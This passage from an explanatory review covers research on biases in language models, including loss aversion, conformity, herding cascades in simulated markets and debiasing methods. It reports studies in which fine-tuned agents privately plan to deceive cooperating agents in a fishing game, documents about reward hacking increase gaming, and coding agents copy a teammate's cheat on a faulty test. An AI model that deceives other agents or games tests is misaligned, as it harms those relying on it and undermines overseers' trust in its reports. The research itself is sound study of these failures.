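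Experimenters call this a demand effect: participants do what they think the researcher wants. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) includes minimising such effects among its basic principles of experimental design. They are a particular risk with assistants, because developers train them to work out what a user wants. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) used prompts to put models into an emotional state and found that even mild fear stopped them from gambling altogether. Their illustration of the model's reasoning includes the line "since the user wants me to show fear, I will avoid gambles". When they induced fear by changing the model's internal activity instead, the shift was smaller and still depended on the payoffs.

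A fairer test would put the abstract in the prompt as background, without the word "only", and ask which bets would earn the most money. It could also include a clearer warning. One of the papers calls loss aversion "disproportionate" and notes that it lowers expected winnings, but that is much weaker than telling the model that the participants made a mistake. The currency experiments are less open to this objection because they asked for the model's own preferences.

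GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B both date from 2024, and newer models may copy less. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) estimated baseline $\lambda$ for nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found values from 0.88 to 1.59, mostly near the neutral value of 1. It didn't test whether a description of loss-averse people would raise these values.

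### Does research on biases teach them to models?

Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that scientific papers on biases can become self-fulfilling prophecies. A model trained on thousands of papers about loss aversion might become loss averse, even though the papers describe it as an error. Their experiments can't show this because they changed only the prompt, not the training.

The near-neutral values in newer models count against the simple idea that reading about loss aversion is enough to make a model loss averse. Loss aversion is among the most famous findings in behavioural economics, and the classic estimate for people is 2.25, so if reading were enough, these models should be well above the neutral value of 1. Papers on biases usually explain the better answer too, so a model could learn from them how to avoid the error. Later training may also have removed loss aversion that the models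 learned from the papers, and results for finished models can't rule that out.

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) found a more complicated pattern in models from 2023 and 2024. On ten questions about beliefs, such as judging probabilities, Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two correctly and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly. But on six questions about preferences, larger and newer models gave more human-like irrational answers, rising from one with Claude 2 to four with Claude 3 Opus. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback made the models' preferences more human. Human feedback would be a different source of bias than papers, but they didn't test this explanation.

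Research papers could also teach a model how participants behave without changing what it does by default. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested this with Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which people judge the length of lines after several others have all given the same wrong answer. About a third of people go along with the group. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B never did when the prompt presented the judgement as an ordinary group task. When the prompt called it a replication of Asch's experiment, the model conformed in 83.3% of trials, sometimes after stating the right answer. With invented symbols in place of lines, it conformed in 39.2%. Two Llama models hardly ever conformed, whether or not the prompt named the experiment.

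gpt-oss-120B conformed when the prompt called the task a "conformity experiment", but knowledge of the experiment alone evidently wasn't enough to make it conform. The name may have prompted the model to act like a typical participant, or it may have worked as an instruction to conform. Bose suggests giving the task a wrong name to test which explanation is right, but hasn't yet done so.

Some biases didn't appear even when the prompt named them. One was the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue a failing project because one has already spent money on it. Bose found almost no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B under any condition, compared with about 35 percentage points in people. The test was easy, though, since the prompt stated that abandoning the project was more cost-effective.

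### Fine-tuning on descriptions of people

A direct test of the training-data version changes how people are described in the text a model is trained on, then measures what the model does. The closest experiment so far is about trust and cooperation. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-32B on different sets of synthetic articles, forum threads and reports about how people use AI chatbots. Every set covered the same tasks, but most users wanted to help others in one set and to exploit them in another.

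The researchers then had the models play a trust game, in which a player can send up to $10 to a partner. The partner receives triple that amount and decides how much to return. When the partner was a person who had exploited others ten times, models trained on the exploitative documents sent $0.08 on average, and those trained on the helpful ones sent $4.30. A model that has learned that people are exploitative has good reason to trust them less, so this difference is not copying.

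Behavior in a fishing game looks more like imitation. Five agents share a lake whose stock doubles every month, up to 100 tons, so they can each take 10 tons a month indefinitely. When one of the five had been trained on the exploitative documents, it took 23.3 tons on average in the first month, and in every run it privately planned to mislead the others. None of those 15 groups sustained the fishery for a year, compared with 14 of 15 when the agent had been trained on the helpful documents. The exploitative documents seem to have changed the model's behavior as well as its expectations, since expecting others to be greedy might justify heavy fishing early but hardly explains planning to deceive four agents that were cooperating.

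Even a small share of such text can change the views a model expresses. When exploitative documents made up 1% of the training text, the model's answers endorsed their view of users 64% of the time, compared with 13% after training on web text alone. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that a source's apparent credibility did not strongly affect what models learned from synthetic documents. This resembles the insensitivity to sample size in the coin-toss experiment.

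Other experiments used descriptions of AI systems, which a model may apply to itself more readily than descriptions of people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on text that included about 1% stories of AI systems behaving either badly or well. The stories of bad behaviour raised the share of harmful choices from 45% to 51%, but only on questions that resembled the stories. The stories of good behaviour lowered it to 9% and also reduced harmful choices on other questions. In an earlier experiment, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues used documents that discussed whether an AI system games its tasks, without showing any examples. Documents that described the system as prone to this raised the trained model's rate of gaming from 4.7% to 9.1%, while those that described it as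 not prone lowered the rate to 3.5%. Further training weakened most of the effects.

None of these studies tested a decision bias such as loss aversion or following the crowd. To test one directly, researchers could fine-tune copies of one model on matched sets of psychology papers. Participants would be loss averse in one set and gain seeking in the other, and half the papers in each set would describe the behaviour as a mistake. The researchers would then offer every copy the same coin-toss bets, with no papers in the prompt.

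Such a test alone could miss an effect. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, trained models on documents about invented characters, including one that loves both owls and acacia trees. Training on the documents alone did not change the models' own stated preferences. But when the researchers then trained a model only to prefer owls, it began to prefer acacias too. Across three characters and two models, the second trait appeared in 23% to 93% of answers. Prompting a model to show the first trait also brought out the second about half the time. Similarly, a model trained on text about loss-averse investors might bet sensibly until someone asks it to behave like a cautious investor.

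## When models see what other models chose

In the experiments with currencies and coin tosses, the description of other people's choices stayed the same whatever the model did. On a real site, each purchase changes the sales count that the next buyer sees. If many of those buyers are AI agents, a product that gains an early lead by chance can attract more sales because of that lead. Whether this happens depends on how the agents weigh the count against their own judgement.

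### How sensible buyers can form a wrong crowd

In 1992, economists published two versions of a theory of how people can make the same mistake by copying one another, even when each person acts sensibly. Abhijit Banerjee wrote one, and Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch wrote the other, calling the effect "informational cascades".

Suppose one of two lamps, A and B, is better, and each is equally likely to be the better one. Each buyer gets a private hint, such as a friend's opinion, that is right two times in three. The buyers choose one after another, and each sees the earlier choices but not the hints behind them. By Bayes' rule, a hint doubles the odds that the lamp it favours is the better one, because (2/3)/(1/3) is 2.

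The first buyer follows their hint and takes, say, lamp A. If the second buyer's hint also favours A, that buyer takes A too. If it favours B, the two hints cancel, and we can assume the second buyer takes B. Later buyers can therefore work out both hints from the two choices.

*Social Learning of Ranking* (2026) explains why the third buyer's position is different. If the first two buyers both took A, the odds for A are 4 to 1. A hint for B halves them to 2 to 1, which still favors A, so the third buyer should take A whatever the hint. The fourth buyer therefore learns nothing from the third's choice, faces the same 4 to 1 odds and also takes A, as does every later buyer.

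The first two hints both favour the better lamp with probability 4/9 and the worse one with probability 1/9. Otherwise they cancel, and the next two buyers start afresh. The chance that the crowd settles on the worse lamp is therefore

$$\frac{1/9}{1/9 + 4/9} = \frac{1}{5}$$

Following still raises each follower's chance of getting the better lamp from 67% to 80%. But the group does far worse than it could. If 101 buyers had each followed only their own hint, the majority would have been wrong less than one time in a thousand.

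A count of thousands of sales may therefore rest on only two hints, so the cascade is fragile and lasts only until someone acts on better information. For example, a buyer whose test of both lamps is right nine times in ten has evidence with odds of 9 to 1, enough to outweigh the crowd's 4 to 1.

### Models with hints of known accuracy

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) gave nine models a problem of this kind. In the medical version, a model chose between two diagnoses using one symptom, which indicated the correct diagnosis 66.7% of the time, and the opinions of up to three equally accurate clinicians. The models chose the more likely diagnosis 94% of the time when the evidence made it 67% likely, 99% of the time when it was 80% likely, and every time when it was 89% likely. Their stated confidence at those three levels averaged 66%, 77% and 86%, close to the correct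 figures. Following the group was a reasonable use of evidence in this task.

The results were less reassuring in the legal version, where clues and experts were right only 55% of the time. The models gave the experts' opinions more than 1.55 times the weight they should have under Bayes' rule, and gave their own clue 0.81 times the correct weight. Overweighting the experts is a small error in itself, since a weight of 1.55 amounts to treating an expert who is right 55% of the time as right 58% of the time.

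In a sequence, however, it matters which weight is larger. An agent that gives another's choice more weight than its own clue copies the first chooser. The cascade then rests on one clue instead of two, and its chance of being wrong rises from 40% to 45%. If agents did the same with the lamp hints, the risk would rise from 20% to 33%.

### Forty-eight songs and parallel worlds

In their Music Lab experiment, published in 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts offered participants 48 songs by unknown bands to sample and download. They divided the participants among nine separate "worlds". In one, participants couldn't see what others had downloaded. In the other eight, each song was shown with its number of earlier downloads in that world. Musical taste has no correct answer against which to judge a crowd's choices, so the experiment compared the worlds instead. The first shows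 what people choose without influence, and the other eight show whether the same songs become popular each time the market starts again.

The songs' success was more unequal and less predictable in the worlds that showed download counts, especially in a second experiment that also ranked the songs by downloads.

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the design with 13 language models. They generated 48 new songs to reduce the risk that the songs had appeared in the models' training data, and used only the titles and lyrics. Each agent had a persona with an age, gender, country and two favourite genres. It saw all 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. Every recommendation added one to the song's count before the next agent's turn.

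Each model populated one independent world of 1,440 agents and, at each of two levels of influence, eight worlds of 720 agents. At both levels, agents saw the counts beside the song titles, which were in random order under weak influence and sorted with the most recommended first under strong influence. That makes 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in all.

### Measuring how far a market drifts

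A song's market share $p_w(i)$ is the fraction of all recommendations in world $w$ that went to song $i$. Divergence measures how far the shares in a world have moved from those in the independent world:

$$D_w = \sum_{i=1}^{48} p_w(i)\,\ln\frac{p_w(i)}{p_{\text{ind}}(i)}$$

It is zero if the shares are identical. The researchers first add half a recommendation to every song in both worlds, because a song with no independent recommendations would otherwise make the result infinite.

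Unpredictability measures how much the eight worlds differ from one another. It is the average gap in a song's share between two worlds, taken over all 28 pairs of worlds and all 48 songs:

$$U = \frac{1}{48}\sum_{i=1}^{48}\;\frac{1}{28}\sum_{j<k}\left|p_j(i)-p_k(i)\right|$$

Divergence can be high while unpredictability is low. This would happen if the same song came first in all eight worlds but few agents recommended it independently.

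Under strong influence, the same model choosing among the same songs produced largely different hits from one world to the next. Unpredictability ($U$) averaged 0.0239 across the 13 models, which is larger than the average song's share of 1/48, or 0.0208. Multiplying $U$ by 24 gives the fraction of recommendations that would have to go to different songs to turn one world into another. That fraction was 57% under strong influence, compared with 7% between random halves of the independent world.

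### Models and people compared

On average, the models' divergence was about nine times the human level under weak influence and four times under strong influence. Those ratios exaggerate the difference in behaviour, because divergence grows roughly with the square of a small shift. For example, if two songs each have half the independent market, a world that splits 60/40 has a divergence of 0.020 and one that splits 80/20 has a divergence of 0.193. The second shift is three times as large as the first, but its divergence is nearly ten times as large.

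The models' independent choices were also more concentrated than people's. A song that agents almost never recommend independently adds a lot to divergence if a cascade makes it popular, so part of the gap between models and people may come from this difference in their independent choices.

The unpredictability measure has neither problem, and it shows a smaller gap. At both levels of influence, the eight models that don't reason before answering were more than twice as unpredictable as people, while the five reasoning models were only modestly more unpredictable. Under strong influence, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people.

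More capable models herded less. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between divergence and a general index of ability was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence. Reasoning models scored much higher on that index, so the study can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of general ability. The study did not include the best current models, which might herd even less.

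The first two columns of figures in the next table give the correlation between the market shares and those in the independent world. The last two give the correlation between the choices of the first 30 agents in a world and those of all later agents.

| Population | Independent world, weak | Independent world, strong | First 30, weak | First 30, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
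| Reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Other models | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

Under strong influence, the first 30 agents practically decided the outcome in the worlds of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. The reasoning models' markets followed independent taste as closely as human markets did under weak influence, and more closely under strong influence. This suggests that models don't always follow the crowd more than people do.

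The figures for the first 30 agents also need careful interpretation, because copies of one model have similar preferences. The first 30 would predict the rest fairly well even if the agents did not influence each other, which would not be true of 30 people with varied preferences.

### Which markets corrected themselves

A cascade is less worrying if good songs eventually recover. To test this, Hashemi and colleagues split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and compared each half's song ranking with the independent ranking. In the human data, the later half was closer to the independent ranking in 15 of 16 worlds. The average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence.

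The models' markets did this unreliably. Some moved towards independent taste and others away from it, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. The markets of more capable models did not always correct themselves. This may matter little for a model like GPT-5, whose market stayed close to independent taste and so had little to correct. In a market like Gemma's, the early accidents stayed in place for all 720 agents, though a longer run might have undone them.

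Part of the problem is how agents find songs. When an agent chooses which four lyrics to read, it sees only titles and recommendation counts, so it is sensible to favour songs that earlier readers recommended. But a count of zero may mean that nobody liked the song or that nobody opened it, and an agent that always picks high counts never finds out which. When agents could open 12 songs instead of four, average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 for non-reasoning models did not help.

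### Why the human comparison is loose

People in Music Lab heard recordings, while the agents only read lyrics. The lyrics probably gave the agents less reason to prefer one song to another, and an agent with weak preferences will rely more on the counts. The people downloaded songs for themselves, while the agents recommended them to others, where popularity is arguably more relevant. People also chose how many songs to sample, though their average of just under four was close to the agents' fixed number.

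The layout also differed under weak influence, where people saw a grid and the models saw a list. Under strong influence both saw a list, but people strongly favoured the top of a list even when its order was random, while most of the models hardly did. Some of the human herding under strong influence may therefore have been a response to position rather than popularity. If so, the fourfold gap understates how much more the models responded to the counts.

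Finally, each artificial market contained copies of a single model. Personas add some variety, but a real shop would have both human customers and agents built on several models, and their errors might partly cancel out. For these reasons, Hashemi and colleagues treat the human figures as a qualitative benchmark. A fair test would give people the same lyrics and task as the models.

### Group size and dissent

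In the song markets, earlier agents produced the counts, so the researchers couldn't choose what each agent saw. In conformity experiments, the researchers write the other participants' answers themselves, which removes the feedback but lets them change one feature at a time.

*Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, 2026) adapted Asch's experiment for 12 open models that can read images. In the main task, a model says which of two coloured squares matches a third. The researchers kept only pictures that the model always got right on its own, then showed it wrong answers from other "participants". In human experiments, conformity levels off once three or four people give the wrong answer, at an error rate of 30% to 40%. Most of the models conformed more and more as the group grew, and some ended up wrong nearly every time.

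The effect was much weaker when the group disagreed. It almost vanished when half the answers were right, and even 20% right answers reduced it clearly. People respond to a single ally in a similar way, but simple counting could explain some of this. In the lamp example, opposite hints cancel, so eight wrong answers and two right ones carry the same weight as six wrong ones. Showing that unanimity itself matters would require that mixed group of ten to sway the model less than a unanimous group of six.

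Conformity also rose steadily as the pictures got harder, as it should if the models were using the group's answers as evidence. But most models conformed more when the prompt said that other participants would see their answer, and models followed members of their own "Group X" more than members of another group. These two effects can't be a sensible use of evidence, because neither an audience nor an arbitrary label has any bearing on which square matches.

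They also cannot come only from the repetition of a letter in the prompt, since the number of repetitions was the same. The models may have learned from text how people behave in groups. They also had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning, which probably made them easier to sway. Answers from "chatbots" influenced them less than answers from unspecified participants, so results from simulated human groups may overstate how much models follow one another.

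### Groups that hold a position against their own bias

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, put the feedback back in. They gave each of 50 copies of a model one of two opinions, then repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it everyone else's opinion and asked which it wanted to support. If $m$ is the share of the group holding opinion A minus the share holding B, the chance that an agent chooses A closely follows

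$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2\beta(m+h)}}$$

This is a logit model like those used for shopping choices. $\beta$ measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and $h$ is the agent's own bias, which is positive if it is towards A. The same equation describes how atoms in a magnet line up with their neighbours.

Take $\beta = 2$ and $h = 0.2$. Facing an evenly divided group, an agent picks A 69% of the time, so a group that starts evenly divided drifts towards A. But if nearly everyone starts with B, the group settles where about 94% hold B and stays there for a very long time. At that point, an agent picks B 94% of the time, which keeps the proportion where it is. This trap exists only if $\beta$ is above 1 and the bias is smaller than

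$$h_c = \sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{\beta}} - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\text{artanh}\sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{\beta}}$$

which is 0.27 for $\beta = 2$. With a stronger bias, the group always returns to A.

The researchers fitted the equation to nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. More than 60% of the pairs fell inside the trap for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a Gemini 2.5 Flash model and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. Groups of Gemma agents always settled on renewable energy over fossil fuels, even when a heavy majority started with fossil fuels. They settled on "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification" when they started evenly split, but nearly always stayed with "biological sex classification" when 90% started there. Adding 35 agents that never changed their opinion could switch such a group to "gender self-identification", and it stayed there after the researchers removed them.

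"Misalignment" is a strong word for this. Some of the pairs, such as pizza and pasta, are matters of taste, and the prompt contains only a list of other agents' opinions. An agent with no memory of its own view and no facts to consider has little to go on except the majority. This may also explain why De Marzo and colleagues report that more advanced models follow the majority more closely, whereas in the song markets the more capable models herded less. The song agents had lyrics to read, and a capable model can make better use of them. When a model sees only a list of votes, greater ability may just mean that it identifies the majority more accurately.

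### Do wrong majorities mislead more than right ones help?

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, asked four small open models 2,500 multiple-choice questions, then showed them answers from six invented peers and asked again. The models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers when the peers were divided and 62.9% when all six gave the same wrong answer, a rise of 47.3 percentage points. Correct peers seemed to have less influence. The models corrected 32.7% of their wrong answers when the peers were divided and 51.5% when all six were right, a rise of 18.8 points.

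The comparison is lopsided, however, because the divided group already favored the right answer. Three of its members gave that answer, and the others each gave a different wrong one. Six right peers only extended that lead, while six wrong peers reversed it. The questions that a model got wrong at first were probably also harder.

A fairer comparison from the same study uses only questions that the models first got wrong. The models switched to the right answer in 51.5% of cases when six peers all gave it, and to a wrong answer in 56.8% of cases when six peers all gave that one. They followed a unanimous group about equally often whether it was right or wrong. This is still a serious weakness, because a model that checked the peers' answer against the question should follow right groups more often.

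The averages also hide large differences between models. When six peers agreed on a wrong answer, Qwen2.5-7B gave up 95.5% of its right answers and Gemma-2-9B gave up 18.4%. When all six gave the right answer, Qwen corrected 98.2% of its errors and Gemma corrected 5.0%.

Qwen's policy would be excellent if the peers had worked independently, but the prompt doesn't indicate whether they did. As with the ten stapler buyers, six peers who all followed the first would provide only as much evidence as one. In a system built from copies of one model, agreement can be weak evidence even when the copies don't see each other's answers, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

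### Copying a cheat

Agents can also copy a teammate's cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating, and explicitly told them not to cheat. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In another experiment, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. Cheating spread even without such labels in networks of 256 agents, where 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem in the same networks, no agents cheated. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an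 accepted cheat. An "accepted" label is some evidence of what the graders tolerate, but the instruction not to cheat still applies. Some agents seem to have copied the code because it showed them a method, regardless of who had written it. When lone agents saw a working cheat with no author attached, the number that cheated rose from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60, and crediting the code to a teammate whose work had been accepted made no further difference.

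## What reduces these biases, and at what cost

An agent that copied nobody would never spread a teammate's cheat, but it would also ignore a teammate who had spotted its mistake. A correction for following the crowd should therefore remove a model's response to cues that carry no information and keep its response to cues that do. Many published tests check for only one of these effects.

A made-up example shows why that matters. An agent chooses between two lamps, one of which is better. In 70% of cases, it takes the lamp with the badge. In the other 30%, it compares the lamps and picks the better one 60% of the time. The table shows how often it chooses the better lamp in three shops.

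| Agent | Badge always on the worse lamp | Badge at random | Badge right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 18% | 53% | 74% |
| Ignores the badge | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Always avoids the badge | 100% | 50% | 20% |
| Follows the badge only where it is reliable | 60% | 60% | 80% |

Ignoring the badge raises the score by 42 percentage points where the badge misleads but lowers it by 14 where the badge is usually right. Avoiding the badge gets a perfect score where it misleads but would do very badly where it is usually right. A researcher who tested only with misleading badges would conclude that avoiding them was the best method. The agent in the last row does well everywhere, but it needs some information about how each shop awards its badges, which few prompts include.

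### Telling the agent what to ignore

The easiest correction is to add a sentence to the prompt. In the September 2025 round of their mock-shop experiment, Allouah and colleagues told the agents to ignore a product's position and judge only its description, price, ratings, number of reviews "and perhaps tags". Another version added that the user was price sensitive. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The last two rows give the badge coefficient as a price premium and in stars, as before.

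| | Ordinary prompt | Ignore position | Ignore position, price-sensitive user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badge coefficient | 2.183 | 1.482 | 0.285 |
| Price coefficient | −1.957 | −2.035 | −6.612 |
| Rating coefficient | 5.739 | 5.965 | 1.453 |
| Top-row coefficient | 0.659 | 0.420 | −0.206 |
| Badge as a price premium | 205% | 107% | 4% |
| Badge in stars | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

An instruction about position lowered the badge coefficient by a third, probably because its phrase "perhaps tags" suggests that tags are optional. Gemini also gave slightly more weight to ratings than before and clearly more to review counts. This is a good result by the two-sided standard, since the badges were random and the ratings were at least meant to describe the product. But the badge was still worth a 107% premium, so the instruction left much of the bias in place.

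Mentioning a price-sensitive user cut the badge coefficient by 87%, mostly because price came to dominate the choice. The rating coefficient also fell, by 75%, so measured in stars the badge lost only about half its value. A rating advantage of a tenth of a star had offset a 34% higher price, but it offset only a 2% higher price once the user was described as price-sensitive. The change was more selective in the other two models, where the badge's value fell from 0.21 stars to roughly zero for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.10 to 0.02 for GPT-4.1.

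Position effects persisted under both instructions. With the instruction to ignore position, the top-row coefficient fell from 1.250 to 1.039 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 1.076 to 0.977 for GPT-4.1. Allouah and colleagues describe these changes as not statistically significant, but Claude's drop is more than three times its standard error, so the instruction probably had some effect, though far too little. Gemini's preference for the top row shrank, and with the price-sensitive user it became a preference for the bottom row, which is no better for a buyer.

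Instructions about order can work better on other tasks. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested debiasing prompts on GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B. On opinion questions, the models had picked the first option more than three-quarters of the time, and the prompts raised their position-independence score by 40.5 points on a 100-point scale. The baseline was a biased prompt, so the gain over an ordinary prompt may be smaller. The score hardly changed when the models compared two texts, and accuracy fell by 4.4 points on problems involving anchoring and sunk costs. Opinion questions give a model little reason to prefer any option, so its tendency to pick the first may be weak and easy to change.

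### Deciding side by side

Yechiam and Tarabeih tried joint evaluation, a correction borrowed from research on people. In their coin-toss experiment, GPT-4o read about cautious or bold participants and then accepted or rejected six bets one after another. In a follow-up, it gave all six answers together. The description of the participants then visibly affected its answers only on the bet of $6 against $6, where accepting and rejecting are worth the same on average, so GPT-4o no longer copied people when doing so would have lost it money.

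Seeing the bets together may have made the pattern obvious, since only the possible loss changes from one bet to the next. The result is promising, especially since the change is free, but it comes from one model and one set of bets. It also doesn't show whether the change would make GPT-4o lose useful information, because the participants' decisions contained none. The result may not carry over to shopping, because the agents in the mock shop saw all eight products on one page and still followed the badge.

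### Letting the model rewrite its own prompt

A more elaborate method has the model remove the cue before it answers. *Cognitive Debiasing Large Language Models for Decision-Making* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes such a method, called self-adaptive cognitive debiasing (SACD). The model splits the prompt into sentences and judges whether each one could bias a decision. It then names the kind of bias and rewrites the sentences that could cause it. It repeats these steps until it finds nothing more to fix, then answers the question.

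One of their tests added a sentence like "Most people think the correct answer is Option B" to questions with two possible answers. The table shows two models' accuracy, in percent, on statements about monetary policy and on biomedical questions. The warning was a sentence telling the model to beware of bias.

| Model and subject | No correction | Warning | SACD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, finance | 46.8 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
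| GPT-3.5 Turbo, biomedicine | 24.6 | 54.0 | 83.0 |
| GPT-4o, finance | 87.0 | 94.0 | 93.0 |
| GPT-4o, biomedicine | 63.0 | 90.0 | 91.0 |

SACD worked far better than a warning for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the two worked equally well for GPT-4o. Lyu and colleagues gave GPT-4o only 100 questions per test, so the differences for that model amount to a single question. SACD was much more useful against several misleading hints at once. When a biomedical prompt contained three, GPT-4o answered 88% of the questions correctly with SACD, but none with the warning or with no intervention.

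The crowd favoured the wrong option in every test case. With only two options, a program that always contradicted the crowd would have scored 100%. The results therefore don't show what SACD would do to a sentence worth keeping, such as "Four specialists who examined the patient favour Option B". SACD checks whether a sentence might sway the decision, and good evidence does that too. Deleting the specialists' opinion would be a mistake, unlike deleting an unsupported claim about "most people", and a user who saw only the final answer would never know it had happened.

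### Dividing fame out of the answer

Instructions and rewriting both depend on the model's cooperation. PopDebias, the method that Abdallah and colleagues propose alongside their PopMCQ benchmark, corrects the answer probabilities afterwards. It assumes that the probability a model gives to option $i$ has two parts:

$$p_i \propto \pi_i\,\phi_i$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the pull of the option's fame and $\phi_i$ is what the model would believe without it, so dividing $p_i$ by $\pi_i$ should recover $\phi_i$. Nobody can observe $\pi_i$ directly. PopDebias approximates the division by multiplying each probability by a weight and rescaling the results to add up to 1:

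$$w_i = 1 - b\,\frac{F_i}{F_{\max}}, \qquad q_i = \frac{p_i w_i}{\sum_j p_j w_j}$$

$F_i$ is the option's fame, measured by Wikipedia page views, and $F_{\max}$ is the fame of the best-known option. $b$ is the estimated strength of the bias, which a small statistical model predicts for each question from features such as the language model's confidence and the fame of its most probable answer. The researchers fit the small model on questions with known answers, by default 10% of the data. A final step moves the probabilities closer together to reduce overconfidence, without changing which answer ranks first.

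In the study's worked example, four answers have fame scores of 0.92, 0.60, 0.35 and 0.40, and the language model gives them probabilities of 40%, 25%, 20% and 15%. With $b = 0.732$, the weights are 0.27, 0.52, 0.72 and 0.68, and the corrected probabilities are 22%, 27%, 30% and 21%. The answer with a fame score of 0.35 now has the highest probability, and it is the correct one. But the formula doesn't take correctness into account, so if the most famous answer had been correct, the same adjustment would have replaced it with a wrong one.

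Whether the division makes sense depends on the questions. If famous answers are right more often than obscure ones, fame is evidence under Bayes' rule and should count toward the probability. The table shows accuracy before and after the correction, averaged over 22 open models.

| Wrong answers offered | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Three at random | 42.5% | 49.6% |
| The three most famous, all more famous than the right answer | 43.8% | 75.8% |
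| Three of graded fame, all more famous than the right answer | 42.4% | 64.5% |
| The most famous, plus two of medium fame | 40.1% | 55.9% |
| Three less famous than the right answer | 43.3% | 45.8% |
| The most famous and two obscure ones, with "None of the above" correct | 14.5% | 25.9% |

PopDebias's 32-point gain against the most famous wrong answers is too large to come from removing a bias, because those answers had not lowered average accuracy. In these questions, the right answer is always the least famous of the four, so a program could score 100% by picking the least famous option without reading the question. PopDebias penalises fame, which raises its accuracy through the same pattern.

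PopDebias also appears to help in the opposite test, raising accuracy by 2.5 points when the right answer is supposed to be the most famous option. The formula can't produce this gain if the right answer really is the most famous. It gives the most famous option the lowest weight, so a wrong answer that is ahead before the correction stays ahead. The gain must come from questions where the benchmark had fallen back on random wrong answers and the right answer wasn't actually the most famous. On questions that do fit the description, PopDebias can only lower accuracy or leave it unchanged, and the published average doesn't show how often it lowers it.

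The test with random wrong answers is the closest to an ordinary exam, and the gain there was 7.2 points. But all of the reported results come from PopMCQ, which includes only questions for which GPT-4o had suggested at least three wrong answers more famous than the right one. Right answers are therefore unusually obscure throughout the dataset, and a penalty on fame would help even a model with no bias. A fair test would fit the method once, apply it to an ordinary set of questions, and report results separately for those with famous right answers.

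PopDebias needs the model's probabilities, which aren't available for most commercial models, so a developer building a shopping agent on one of those models couldn't use it. The developer could use prompts instead, but they helped little on PopMCQ. On the hardest multi-step questions with famous wrong answers, a warning about popular options raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 45.5% to 48.3% and lowered Qwen2.5-7B's from 42.0% to 37.8%.

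### Repairing the ratings

Correcting the model itself could remove a bias for every user. Preference training amplifies whatever the ratings reward, so one option is to correct the ratings. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for reward models in which they had measured a bias toward length, lists, jargon, vagueness and flattery.

The researchers started with pairs of answers in which neither had the unwanted feature. GPT-4o then rewrote the answer people had rejected to add the feature, for instance by filling it with jargon. The other answer stayed labeled as the preferred one. The researchers fine-tuned a reward model on these new pairs, mixed with ordinary rated answers to keep it from drifting. After enough such pairs, the model should stop treating jargon as a sign of quality.

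On average, the reward models disagreed with most people on 32.5% of pairs, down from 39.4%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, stayed about the same. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues explain that the models had not been favouring these two features more than people did, so the training overcorrected.

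The design makes overcorrection likely. The feature appears only in the losing answer of each new pair, so a model can learn to penalize lists when it should ignore them. Preference training would amplify that mistake as readily as the original one, so a repaired reward model with a slight preference for plain language could make a language model avoid jargon as strongly as the original ratings made it use jargon.

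Adding "best-selling" only to rejected recommendations could therefore teach a model to avoid best-sellers. A better dataset would add the phrase to good and bad recommendations equally often, so that it no longer predicts which one is preferred. It would also keep some cases where sales figures are helpful. Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't test popularity. They also changed only the reward models, so it isn't known how much of the improvement would carry over to a language model trained with them.

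### Editing activations

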